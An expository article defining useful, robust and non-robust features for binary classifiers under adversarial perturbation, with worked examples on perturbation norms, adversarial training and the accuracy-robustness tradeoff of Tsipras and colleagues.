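# Useful, Robust and Non-Robust Features: Formal Definitions for Binary Classification under Adversarial Perturbation

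## What are the classifier, the features and the attack?

Binary classification is the task of assigning one of two labels to an input, such as deciding whether a handwritten digit is a 3 or a 7. Programs that learn such a task from examples often do very well on ordinary inputs but fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced much of this weakness to the data. Ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. To make this claim precise, they defined when a feature, a number computed from the input, is useful, robustly useful, or useful but non-robust. These definitions depend on what the classifier is, what counts as a feature and exactly what the attacker may do.

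### Labels, risk and the best possible classifier

A probability distribution D generates pairs (x, y). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the label y is +1 or −1. A classifier C is a function that takes x and returns +1 or −1. Its standard risk is the probability that it errs on a fresh pair from D:

P[C(x) ≠ y].

Nobody knows D in practice. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that a learning algorithm works from a finite sample of pairs and can only measure how often a classifier errs on that sample. A low error rate there guarantees little by itself, since a function could memorise every pair and get everything else wrong. The definitions of usefulness avoid this difficulty because they refer to D itself.

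The same x can occur with either label. For example, a badly written digit may have been meant as a 3 on one occasion and a 7 on another. The regression function η(x) = E[y | x] is the expected label at x. Because y is +1 or −1, η(x) equals 2P(y = +1 | x) − 1 and lies between −1 and 1. If x has the label +1 nine times out of ten, then η(x) = 0.8. Predicting +1 at that x is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, and predicting −1 is wrong with probability 0.9.

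The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely label at every x, which is the sign of η(x). No classifier has a lower standard risk. It errs with probability (1 − |η(x)|)/2 at each x, so this error is zero only where x determines the label. The derivation doesn't involve the points near x, so a Bayes classifier can be optimal on unaltered inputs and easy to attack.

### Features, and a network as a linear classifier

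A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers. For images, the brightness of one pixel is a feature, and so is the average brightness of the left half. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a function that measures how "furry" an image is. A function counts as a feature even if people can't see or name the quantity it computes.

The definitions use features that have been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on D. For example, if a pixel has mean brightness 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, the corresponding feature is f(x) = (brightness − 0.4)/0.2, and a brightness of 0.6 gives f(x) = 1. Without this step, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as strongly related to the label. The scaling also applies to the attacker's changes, so raising this pixel's brightness by 0.1 raises the feature by 0.5. Constant functions are excluded because their variance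 is 0 and no scaling can make it 1.

A representation is a list of features that a classifier uses together. Neural networks supply the main example. A network passes the pixels through many layers of simple operations, and the last layer only takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it. Those numbers, the activations of the penultimate layer, are what Ilyas and colleagues count as the network's features. Written this way, the classifier is

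C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f f(x)),

where the sum runs over the features f in the representation, w_f is the weight on f, b is a constant called the bias, and sgn returns the sign. All the complication of a deep network sits inside the functions f. What remains on top is a linear classifier.

Suppose a network has two features, with weights 1 and 2, and bias 0. An image with f₁(x) = 1.2 and f₂(x) = −0.5 has the score 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the network predicts +1. If a change to the image lowers f₂ by 0.2 and leaves f₁ the same, the score becomes 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and the prediction flips. The attacker cannot change f₂ directly and must find a change to the pixels that alters it.

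Standard training does not protect against this. It adjusts the features and weights to lower the average loss, which measures how badly the score fits the label. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, −y(b + Σ w_f f(x)), falls as the score agrees more with the label, but it has no term for how easily a perturbation can change a feature.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007 each, which matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional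 neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. The two pictures look the same to a person.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still described machine-learning systems as vulnerable. Their examples include altered images that led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs.

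### What the attacker may change

A claim that a classifier resists attack has to specify which attacks are allowed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) does this with a set of allowed perturbations, Δ(x), for each data point x. The attacker, who knows the classifier and the true label, picks any change δ in Δ(x), and the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. The set may vary with x. For instance, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, no allowed change can make a white pixel brighter.

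For images, Δ(x) would ideally contain the changes that leave the picture looking the same to a person. Nobody has a formula for that, so researchers mostly use a ball, the set of all δ whose size is at most some radius ε. Mądry and colleagues used one such ball and suggested better measures of perceptual similarity as future work. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, mention rotations, translations and smooth deformations as other choices, and consider the right Δ to depend on the domain.

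The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it:

- the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

An image with only two pixels is enough to show the difference. Let the radius be 0.1.

| Change to the two pixels | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Balls of radius 0.1 that contain it |
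|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| (0.07, 0.07) | 0.14 | 0.099 | 0.07 | ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| (0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.141 | 0.10 | ℓ∞ |

A perturbation radius means little unless its norm is also given. For an image with two pixels, one along each axis, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond inside the ℓ2 disc of the same radius, and the disc is inside the ℓ∞ square. The gaps between the balls widen quickly as the number of pixels grows. In a 28 by 28 image, changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a perturbation of size ε in ℓ∞, 28ε in ℓ2 and 784ε in ℓ1.

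### How far a small change can move a score

For a linear score w·x + b, where w·x stands for the sum of each pixel times its weight, a change δ moves the score by w·δ. The most it can move is the radius times the dual norm of w:

max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε = ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The dual norm of w is thus the most that the linear function can change per unit of radius. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the identity from Hölder's inequality, but the two-pixel image also shows why it holds. Let w = (3, −4). An ℓ∞ attacker can change both pixels by ε, so raising the first and lowering the second increases the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. An ℓ1 attacker can change the pixels by a total of ε and does best by lowering only the second, whose weight is larger in absolute value, which increases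 the score by 4ε. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving the image in the direction of w, which increases the score by 5ε, since √(9 + 16) = 5.

The distance from x to the decision boundary, the line where the score is zero, is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of w. With a score of 0.7 and the same w, the attacker needs a radius of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.14 in ℓ2 or 0.175 in ℓ1.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to images have such large effects. If w has n entries of average absolute size m, an ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. They tested logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score to a probability using a smooth curve, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images attacked at an ℓ∞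 radius of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That radius is relatively large, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

Deep networks have no such exact formula. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the network near x by a linear function and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They used this method, called the fast gradient sign method, to alter an image of a panda so that GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon.

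### Risk under attack, and training against it

The corrupted-instance risk is the probability that some allowed change makes the prediction differ from the label of the original input:

P[there is a δ in Δ(x) with C(x + δ) ≠ y].

Zhao calls the corrupted-instance risk robust risk, and much of the literature calls it adversarial risk. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Every ball contains the zero change, so the attacker can always leave x as it is, and the corrupted-instance risk is never below the standard risk. The formula compares the prediction on x + δ with the original label y, which is reasonable if no allowed change turns a 3 into a real 7. Learning theorists have other definitions for cases where this is in doubt.

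For a linear classifier and a ball of radius ε, the attack succeeds when the margin y(w·x + b) is smaller than ε‖w‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. The margin is positive when the score w·x + b has the right sign. The corrupted-instance risk is therefore the probability that the margin is below ε‖w‖_q, ignoring exact ties. The 99% error on 3s and 7s measures this risk, because the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst perturbation for a linear model. On a deep network, an attack may miss perturbations that work, so its success rate gives only a lower bound on the risk. Ruling out every attack requires a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball.

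Adversarial training builds the attacker into the learning procedure. In place of the average loss, it minimises the average of the worst loss within reach:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for everything that training adjusts and L is the loss. Mądry and colleagues treat this as one problem nested in another. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on what the attack finds. They carry out the attack by projected gradient descent, which takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats. The attack has to run afresh at every training step, which makes the method expensive.

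In the linear case one can solve the inner problem by hand. Logistic regression has the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), and the worst ℓ∞ perturbation cuts every margin by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore amounts to minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues state this result, but their printed formula also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which gives that term the wrong sign when y = −1. They also trained a neural network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial digits, and its error under the fast gradient sign attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used their stronger attack for both training and testing, and reported robust accuracy above 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

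### Where the vocabulary came from

Tsipras and colleagues introduced the distinction between robust and non-robust features in 2018, within a single artificial data model, to show that high standard accuracy can rule out high robust accuracy. Later that year, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, by Garg, Sharan and colleagues, defined robust features without using labels, as functions that stay stable under perturbation but vary substantially across the data. Such functions need not be related to the label. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues loosely followed the setting of Tsipras and colleagues and gave the general definitions, which apply to any feature, distribution D and perturbation set Δ.

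## When is a feature useful, robustly useful, or useful but non-robust?

Ilyas and colleagues classify features by the expected product of the label and the feature, computed once on ordinary inputs and once under adversarial perturbation. The signs of the two results determine the category.

### The three definitions

Let f be a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 on the distribution D. For a number ρ > 0, f is ρ-useful if

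E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ.

The product y f(x) is positive when f has the same sign as the label, and it grows as f moves further from zero on the correct side. If 7s have the label +1 and 3s the label −1, a feature that tends to be high on 7s and low on 3s gives y f(x) a positive average. A 0.5-useful feature is also 0.4-useful, so Ilyas and colleagues write ρ_D(f) for the largest ρ for which f is ρ-useful. This is the usefulness of f, and it equals E[y f(x)].

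The next definition brings in the attacker. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for a number γ > 0, if

E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

The infimum, inf, is the lowest value the attacker can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The attacker lowers f as far as Δ(x) permits when the label is +1 and raises it as far as Δ(x) permits when the label is −1. The left-hand side is the robust usefulness of f.

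A useful, non-robust feature is one that is ρ-useful "for some ρ bounded away from zero" but not γ-robust for any γ ≥ 0. Such a feature fails the robustness condition even at γ = 0, so its robust usefulness must be negative. On average, it points towards the right label on ordinary inputs and towards the wrong one under attack.

Later authors have repeated these definitions with small changes. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) add that f should be measurable, since otherwise E[y f(x)] may not exist. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) makes a more important change. In the original definition, the attacker works against f alone, so each feature faces its own worst perturbation. Mouton and colleagues instead use the single perturbation that most increases the loss of the whole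 network, and call a feature robust if it stays correlated with its class under that perturbation. This test is easier to pass because the perturbation is only one member of Δ(x), so it can't push y f(x + δ) below the infimum. A feature may pass only because the perturbation targeted other features.

### Scaling, signs and "bounded away from zero"

The definitions need features with mean 0 because the labels may be unbalanced. If 90% of labels are +1, the constant function f(x) = 1 has E[y f(x)] = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it carries no information about x. When f has mean 0, E[y f(x)] is the covariance of the feature and the label. Since f also has variance 1, usefulness equals the correlation coefficient times the standard deviation of y, which is 1 when both labels are equally common and 0.6 in the example.

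If a feature f is negatively correlated with the label, flipping its sign makes it useful. For example, if E[y f(x)] = −0.3, then −f has usefulness 0.3.

Mathematicians normally use "bounded away from zero" for a family of numbers that all stay above some fixed positive constant. One feature on one distribution has a single usefulness value, so the phrase adds nothing to ρ > 0 unless someone fixes a threshold beforehand or considers a family of problems.

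An example of such a family is the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, as given by Cagnetta and colleagues. It includes d weak coordinates, each equal to 10y/√d plus independent standard normal noise. After scaling, one weak coordinate has usefulness 10/√(d + 100), which is about 0.1 for d = 10,000 and 0.01 for d = 1,000,000. This is always positive but approaches zero as d grows. The average of all d weak coordinates, scaled in the same way, has usefulness 10/√101, or 0.995, for every d. In experiments the threshold is usually informal. For instance, *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) counts features with ρ ≈ 0 as not useful.

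### The most useful feature

Usefulness can't exceed 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, E[UV] ≤ √(E[U²] E[V²]) for any two random quantities U and V. With U = y and V = f(x), both averages under the root are 1, so E[y f(x)] ≤ 1.

A sharper limit comes from the regression function η(x) = E[y | x]. Averaging first over the labels that occur at each x gives

E[y f(x)] = E[η(x) f(x)].

Since f has mean 0, subtracting the constant E[η(x)] from η(x) doesn't change the right-hand side. Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

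E[y f(x)] = E[(η(x) − E[η(x)]) f(x)] ≤ sd(η(x)),

where sd is the standard deviation. Equality holds only when f is proportional to η(x) − E[η(x)], so the most useful feature is

f*(x) = (η(x) − E[η(x)]) / sd(η(x)),

and its usefulness is sd(η(x)). If η is the same at every x, the input says nothing about the label and no feature is useful.

The most useful feature generally differs from the Bayes classifier, which keeps only the sign of η(x). Suppose that a third of the digits are clear 7s with η = 0.8, a third are clear 3s with η = −0.8, and a third are illegible with η = 0. The most useful feature takes the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0 on these groups, and its usefulness is the standard deviation of η, √(2 × 0.64/3) = 0.653. A Bayes classifier has to give the illegible digits some label. If it labels them all 7s, its output, centred and scaled, is a feature with usefulness only 0.566. Guessing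 doesn't increase the classifier's standard risk, but it adds variance to the feature without increasing its covariance with the label.

Statisticians knew this result in another form before anyone studied adversarial examples. The maximal correlation of two random variables is the highest correlation between any function of one and any function of the other. According to *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (2015), Alfréd Rényi used Cauchy-Schwarz to reduce this search over two functions to a search over one. *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015) explains that once one function is fixed, the best choice for the other is proportional to the conditional expectation of the first. If the label has two values, there is only one function of y to consider, up to sign. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013)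 notes that a simple formula exists in this case. When the two labels are equally common, the maximal correlation of x and y is sd(η(x)).

### Robust usefulness of a linear feature

Robust usefulness never exceeds usefulness if the attacker may leave x unchanged. Setting δ = 0 gives y f(x), so the infimum is at most y f(x) for every input, and therefore on average. Usefulness lies between −1 and 1, but robust usefulness can fall far below −1 because the attacker can push f to values it never takes on ordinary data.

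Reversing the sign of a non-robust feature doesn't make it robustly useful, because the attacker sees which feature is in use and adapts to it. If f has usefulness 0.6, then −f has usefulness −0.6, and its robust usefulness is −0.6 or lower.

For most features nobody can compute the infimum exactly. Linear features are an exception. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers data with E[x] = 0 and features of the form

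f(x) = a·x / ‖a‖_Σ, where Σ = E[xxᵀ] and ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa).

The vector a contains one weight for each pixel. The matrix Σ contains the average product of every pair of pixels, which is their covariance because the means are zero. The norm ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a·x, so dividing by it gives f variance 1.

Suppose the attacker may add any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Because f is linear,

y f(x + δ) = y f(x) + y a·δ / ‖a‖_Σ.

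Only the second term depends on δ. The ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so the attacker can reach the same lowest value for either label. That value is −ε‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_* is the dual norm of a, the largest value of a·δ over all δ of size at most 1. It doesn't depend on x either. Taking the average gives

robust usefulness = E[y f(x)] − ε‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ.

A linear feature's robust usefulness decreases at a constant rate as the radius grows. That rate, ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ, is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a·x, divided by how much a·x varies on ordinary data.

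The critical radius is the radius at which the line reaches zero:

critical radius = E[y f(x)] ‖a‖_Σ / ‖a‖_* = E[y a·x] / ‖a‖_*.

The standard deviation cancels out of the critical radius. If both labels are equally common, E[y a·x] is half the difference between the average of a·x over inputs labelled +1 and its average over inputs labelled −1. Adding zero-mean noise to the pixels, independently of the label, makes a linear feature less useful but does not change its critical radius.

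Goh used the formula to plot usefulness against robustness for a set of linear features that distinguish trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the singular vectors of the data, which are patterns ordered by how strongly the images vary along them. Under an ℓ2 attack, the patterns with fine detail were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones. None of the features was clearly useful but non-robust, so Goh constructed some by combining patterns.

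### An example in one dimension

Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability and let x = y + z, where z is standard normal noise. The variance of x is 1 + 1 = 2, so the scaled feature is f(x) = x/√2. Its usefulness is

E[y(y + z)]/√2 = 1/√2 = 0.707.

An attacker who can shift x by up to ε moves it by ε towards the wrong side, which lowers y f(x) by ε/√2. The robust usefulness is therefore (1 − ε)/√2, and the critical radius is 1.

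| Radius ε | Robust usefulness | Inputs on which f keeps the right sign under attack | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 84% | robustly useful |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 69% | robustly useful |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | neither |
| 1.5 | −0.354 | 31% | useful, non-robust |
| 3 | −1.414 | 2% | useful, non-robust |

At ε = 1 the attacker can move the centre of each class to 0, and the attacked inputs have the same distribution for both labels. At ε = 1.5 the attacker can make the classes switch sides of 0, with the positive inputs centred at −0.5 and the negative ones at 0.5.

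The most useful feature here is the regression function η(x) = tanh(x), scaled to variance 1. Its usefulness equals the standard deviation of tanh(x), about 0.742, so it is slightly more useful than x/√2. Because tanh(x) is increasing and symmetric about zero, the attacker's best move is the same shift, and the critical radius is again 1.

### The gap at zero, and other versions of the definitions

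The feature in the row for ε = 1 is useful, but the definitions make it neither robustly useful nor non-robust. Its robust usefulness is exactly 0, and a robustly useful feature needs at least some γ > 0. A non-robust feature must fail the inequality for every γ ≥ 0, but this one satisfies it at γ = 0. This gap occurs only when robust usefulness is exactly 0, so it rarely matters for measured features, but a theorem about "all useful features" has to cover that case.

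*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a non-robust feature as one that is useful but not γ-robust for γ > 0. If this means that no positive γ works, the gap closes and the feature at ε = 1 is non-robust. If γ is instead a threshold chosen in advance, more features count as non-robust. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the feature is already non-robust at ε = 0.5, where its robust usefulness is 0.354.

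The definitions also extend to representations. A representation is useful if some function of its features is useful, and robustly useful if some function of them is robustly useful. One robustly useful feature is therefore enough to make the whole representation robustly useful, however many non-robust features it also contains.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, depart further from the original definitions. They treat the sign of f as a prediction and measure its accuracy instead of its correlation with the label. A feature is useful if it predicts better than always guessing the more common label, and non-robust only if an attacker can reduce its accuracy to zero or nearly zero. They chose accuracy because it extends naturally to more than two classes, but the two versions can disagree. At ε = 1.5, the feature x/√2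 has negative robust usefulness, so it is non-robust under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. It still has the right sign on 31% of attacked inputs, so it is robust under Tsilivis and Kempe's. The two versions would plausibly agree that it is non-robust only at a radius of about 3, where it has the right sign on 2% of attacked inputs. A claim that a network relies on non-robust features can therefore depend on which version the paper uses.

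### What training does with each kind of feature

Averaged over D, the simple loss of Ilyas and colleagues, −y(b + Σ w_f f(x)), or correlation loss, is

−b E[y] − Σ w_f E[y f(x)].

Each feature affects the loss only through its weight and its usefulness. The perturbation set Δ doesn't appear in the loss, so training doesn't favor a robust feature over a non-robust one of equal usefulness. The loss could fall forever if the weights were unbounded, so one has to restrict their size. If the squares of the weights may sum to at most 1, the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to its feature's usefulness.

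Ilyas and colleagues write that usefulness is all that distinguishes features when one minimises classification loss. This is exactly true for the correlation loss. With other losses, such as squared error, the relationships between features also matter. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a second feature measures only the noise z. Its usefulness is 0, but subtracting it from x leaves exactly y, so training on squared error gives it a large weight.

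Adversarial training minimises the average loss under attack. For the correlation loss, when both labels are equally common and the weights are not negative, this average is at most

−Σ w_f E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y f(x + δ)].

Increasing the weight on a feature with negative robust usefulness raises this bound. The actual loss can be lower than the bound because the attacker must choose one δ for all features, and the perturbation that does the most damage to one feature may do little to another. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as preventing the classifier from learning a non-robust combination of features. Adversarial training doesn't have to remove every feature that is non-robust by itself.

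In some examples a single perturbation is worst for all features, which makes the bound exact. Wang and colleagues describe data with seven coordinates. Coordinate i equals s_i y with probability 0.8 and −s_i y with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The size s_i is 0.01 for four coordinates and 1 for the other three. After scaling, all seven have usefulness 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.02, a coordinate of size s_i has robust usefulness 0.6 − 0.02/s_i, which is −1.4 for the four small coordinates and 0.58 for the three large ones.

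With the limit on squared weights, standard training on the correlation loss gives all seven coordinates equal weight, which amounts to a majority vote. The vote is right 96.7% of the time on ordinary inputs and never under attack, since the attacker can turn all four small coordinates against the label. Adversarial training gives the small coordinates zero weight. A vote among the three large ones is right 89.6% of the time, with or without the attack. (Wang and colleagues print 94.4% and 88.0%, because their formula counts some of the errors more than once.)

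The same pattern appears for classes with normally distributed noise. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the linear classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk under an ℓ∞ attack. The classifier's weights come from soft-thresholding the class mean, which moves each entry towards zero by ε and sets entries of size ε or less to zero. When the two classes have means μ and −μ and are equally common, a coordinate's critical radius is the size of its entry in μ. The classifier therefore drops every coordinate whose critical radius is ε or less and reduces the weight of the rest.

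Adversarial training doesn't always change the result. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, a 2021 paper on the same linear loss, studies training under different limits on the weights. If the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 1, standard and adversarial training both put all the weight on the coordinate with the largest mean, provided that this mean is at least ε. In that case, standard training already selects a feature that survives the attack.

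No comparable derivation covers deep networks, which learn their features as well as the weights. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and offers an explanation that applies to models that learn to reproduce their input. In that paper, a feature is non-robust if an attack substantially changes its value, whether or not the feature predicts a class label. Each feature that the attacker flips adds to the loss, so a model can lower its adversarial loss by dropping the features that are easiest to flip. The paper presents this argument as conceptual, not as a formal derivation.

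## Why do the categories depend on the data distribution?

Usefulness and robust usefulness are both averages over D, so a feature has no category until D is specified. For example, suppose a feature averages 10,000 pixels, each equal to ηy plus independent standard normal noise. The two labels are equally common, and an ℓ∞ attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.06. The average then equals ηy plus noise with standard deviation 0.01, and the feature's critical radius is η.

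| η | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.06 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | not useful |
| 0.03 | 0.949 | −0.949 | useful, non-robust |
| 0.06 | 0.986 | 0 | useful, but neither robust nor non-robust |
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.398 | robustly useful |

Only the data distribution D differs between the rows. Every row has the same attacker and the same feature, apart from the positive constant that scales the feature to variance 1.

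In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues call a coordinate non-robust when the attacker's radius is at least the absolute value of the coordinate's class mean. The category therefore depends on the data distribution through that mean, but not on the shape of the noise. For single coordinates, this definition agrees with that of Ilyas and colleagues except when the radius equals the absolute value of the mean, in which case Balcan and colleagues count the coordinate as non-robust.

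### One reliable coordinate and many weak ones

The row for η = 0.03 is a case of the model that Tsipras and colleagues used to introduce robust and non-robust features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The coordinate x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is normal with mean ηy and variance 1, and all the coordinates are independent given y. This case has p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06.

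The coordinate x₁ already has mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the attacker can lower this by 0.06. The average of the weak coordinates has variance 0.03² + 1/10,000 = 0.001, so its usefulness is 0.03/√0.001 = 0.949. The attacker can shift the average by 0.06, which moves its class means from ±0.03 to ∓0.03 and reverses the sign of its usefulness.

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy of its sign | The same under attack |
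|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| one weak coordinate | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| average of all weak coordinates | 0.949 | −0.949 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The attack hardly affects the accuracy of a single weak coordinate, which is close to guessing anyway. Averaging 10,000 of them divides the noise by 100, because independent errors largely cancel. It does not reduce the attacker's shift at all, because the attacker pushes every coordinate in the same direction. (An ℓ2 attacker with the same radius would harm x₁ more than the average.)

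x₁ withstands this attacker, but a change of distribution can still make it useless. Its usefulness is 2p − 1. If x₁ agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training data but only 30% of the time in deployment, its usefulness falls from 0.90 to −0.40 without any attack. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies data with such a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in general. In its analysis, training on ℓ∞ perturbations of moderately biased data can help a classifier handle the shift. On highly skewed data, the benefit can remain if the core feature, which is related to the label in both settings, separates the classes more clearly.

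### A limit on every classifier

The most accurate feature in the table is also the one that fails under attack. A classifier might conceivably combine the features in some cleverer way and avoid the problem, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. Their Theorem 2.1 covers any classifier, linear or not. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

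pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof uses an attack that leaves x₁ unchanged and subtracts 2ηy from every weak coordinate, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as on unperturbed inputs with the opposite label.

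An attacked input with label +1 on which x₁ is right has x₁ = +1 and weak coordinates typical of the label −1. An ordinary input with label −1 on which x₁ is wrong looks exactly the same. A classifier that predicts +1 on such inputs is right about the attacked ones and wrong about the ordinary ones. Since x₁ is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, giving up one percentage point of standard accuracy here gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

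To complete the argument, let u be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs where x₁ is wrong, and v its error rate on ordinary inputs where x₁ is right. Then

standard risk = (1 − p)u + pv,

accuracy under this attack = pu + (1 − p)v.

Because p is at least 1/2, the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard risk. Stronger attacks cannot raise this accuracy.

The Bayes classifier for this model predicts the sign of 2.94x₁ + 600m, where m is the average of the weak coordinates. It is right on 99.95% of ordinary inputs, but the theorem limits its robust accuracy to 1.0%, and the attack in the proof reduces it to 0.6%. The classifier sgn(x₁) has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which matches the theorem's limit for δ = 0.05. No classifier has higher robust accuracy, because a standard risk δ below 5% limits robust accuracy to 19δ, which is less than 95%, and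 a standard risk above 5% means that accuracy is below 95% even without the attack.

More training data can help a learner approach the best classifier for D, but it can't remove the limit. The theorem applies to every function from inputs to labels, including the Bayes classifier, which requires complete knowledge of D. Tsipras and colleagues contrast their model with one that Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers analysed in 2018, where robust learning needs many more samples than standard learning, but a learner with enough samples can find a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

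The amount of training data can still affect how the conflict appears in practice. In 2018 experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training sets were small, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were large. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% and lowered standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that every classifier of photographs faces a similar limit, because the experiment tested only the classifiers that these training methods found.

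### Distributions without the conflict

Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two coordinates in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. The coordinate x₂ predicts the label but is non-robust. Standard training uses x₂ and finds a decision boundary that is accurate on ordinary data but fails under attack. Adversarial training ignores x₂ and finds a boundary that classifies every input correctly, attacked or not.

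Changing one number in the model of Tsipras and colleagues has a similar effect. If p = 1, x₁ always equals the label. The average of the weak coordinates is still useful and non-robust, with the same values of 0.949 and −0.949, but sgn(x₁) is now always correct, even under attack. Theorem 2.1 no longer restricts anything, because p/(1 − p) grows without bound as p approaches 1.

Standard training can still miss this classifier. On the correlation loss with a limit on the squared weights, each weight is proportional to its feature's usefulness, so the score is approximately proportional to

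x₁ + 0.03(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}).

The weak coordinates contribute 9y to this score on average, while x₁ contributes only y. The resulting classifier is right on 99.96% of ordinary inputs but only 0.4% of attacked ones. Training on squared error would avoid the problem here, because x₁ fits the label exactly and the weak coordinates could only add noise. Ilyas and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in their own example, any standard loss leads to the non-robust boundary.

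The existence of a useful non-robust feature therefore doesn't imply that making a classifier robust reduces its accuracy. It does so in the original model because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time and the non-robust features can correct its errors. This is why Zhao states that the trade-off holds for some distributions.

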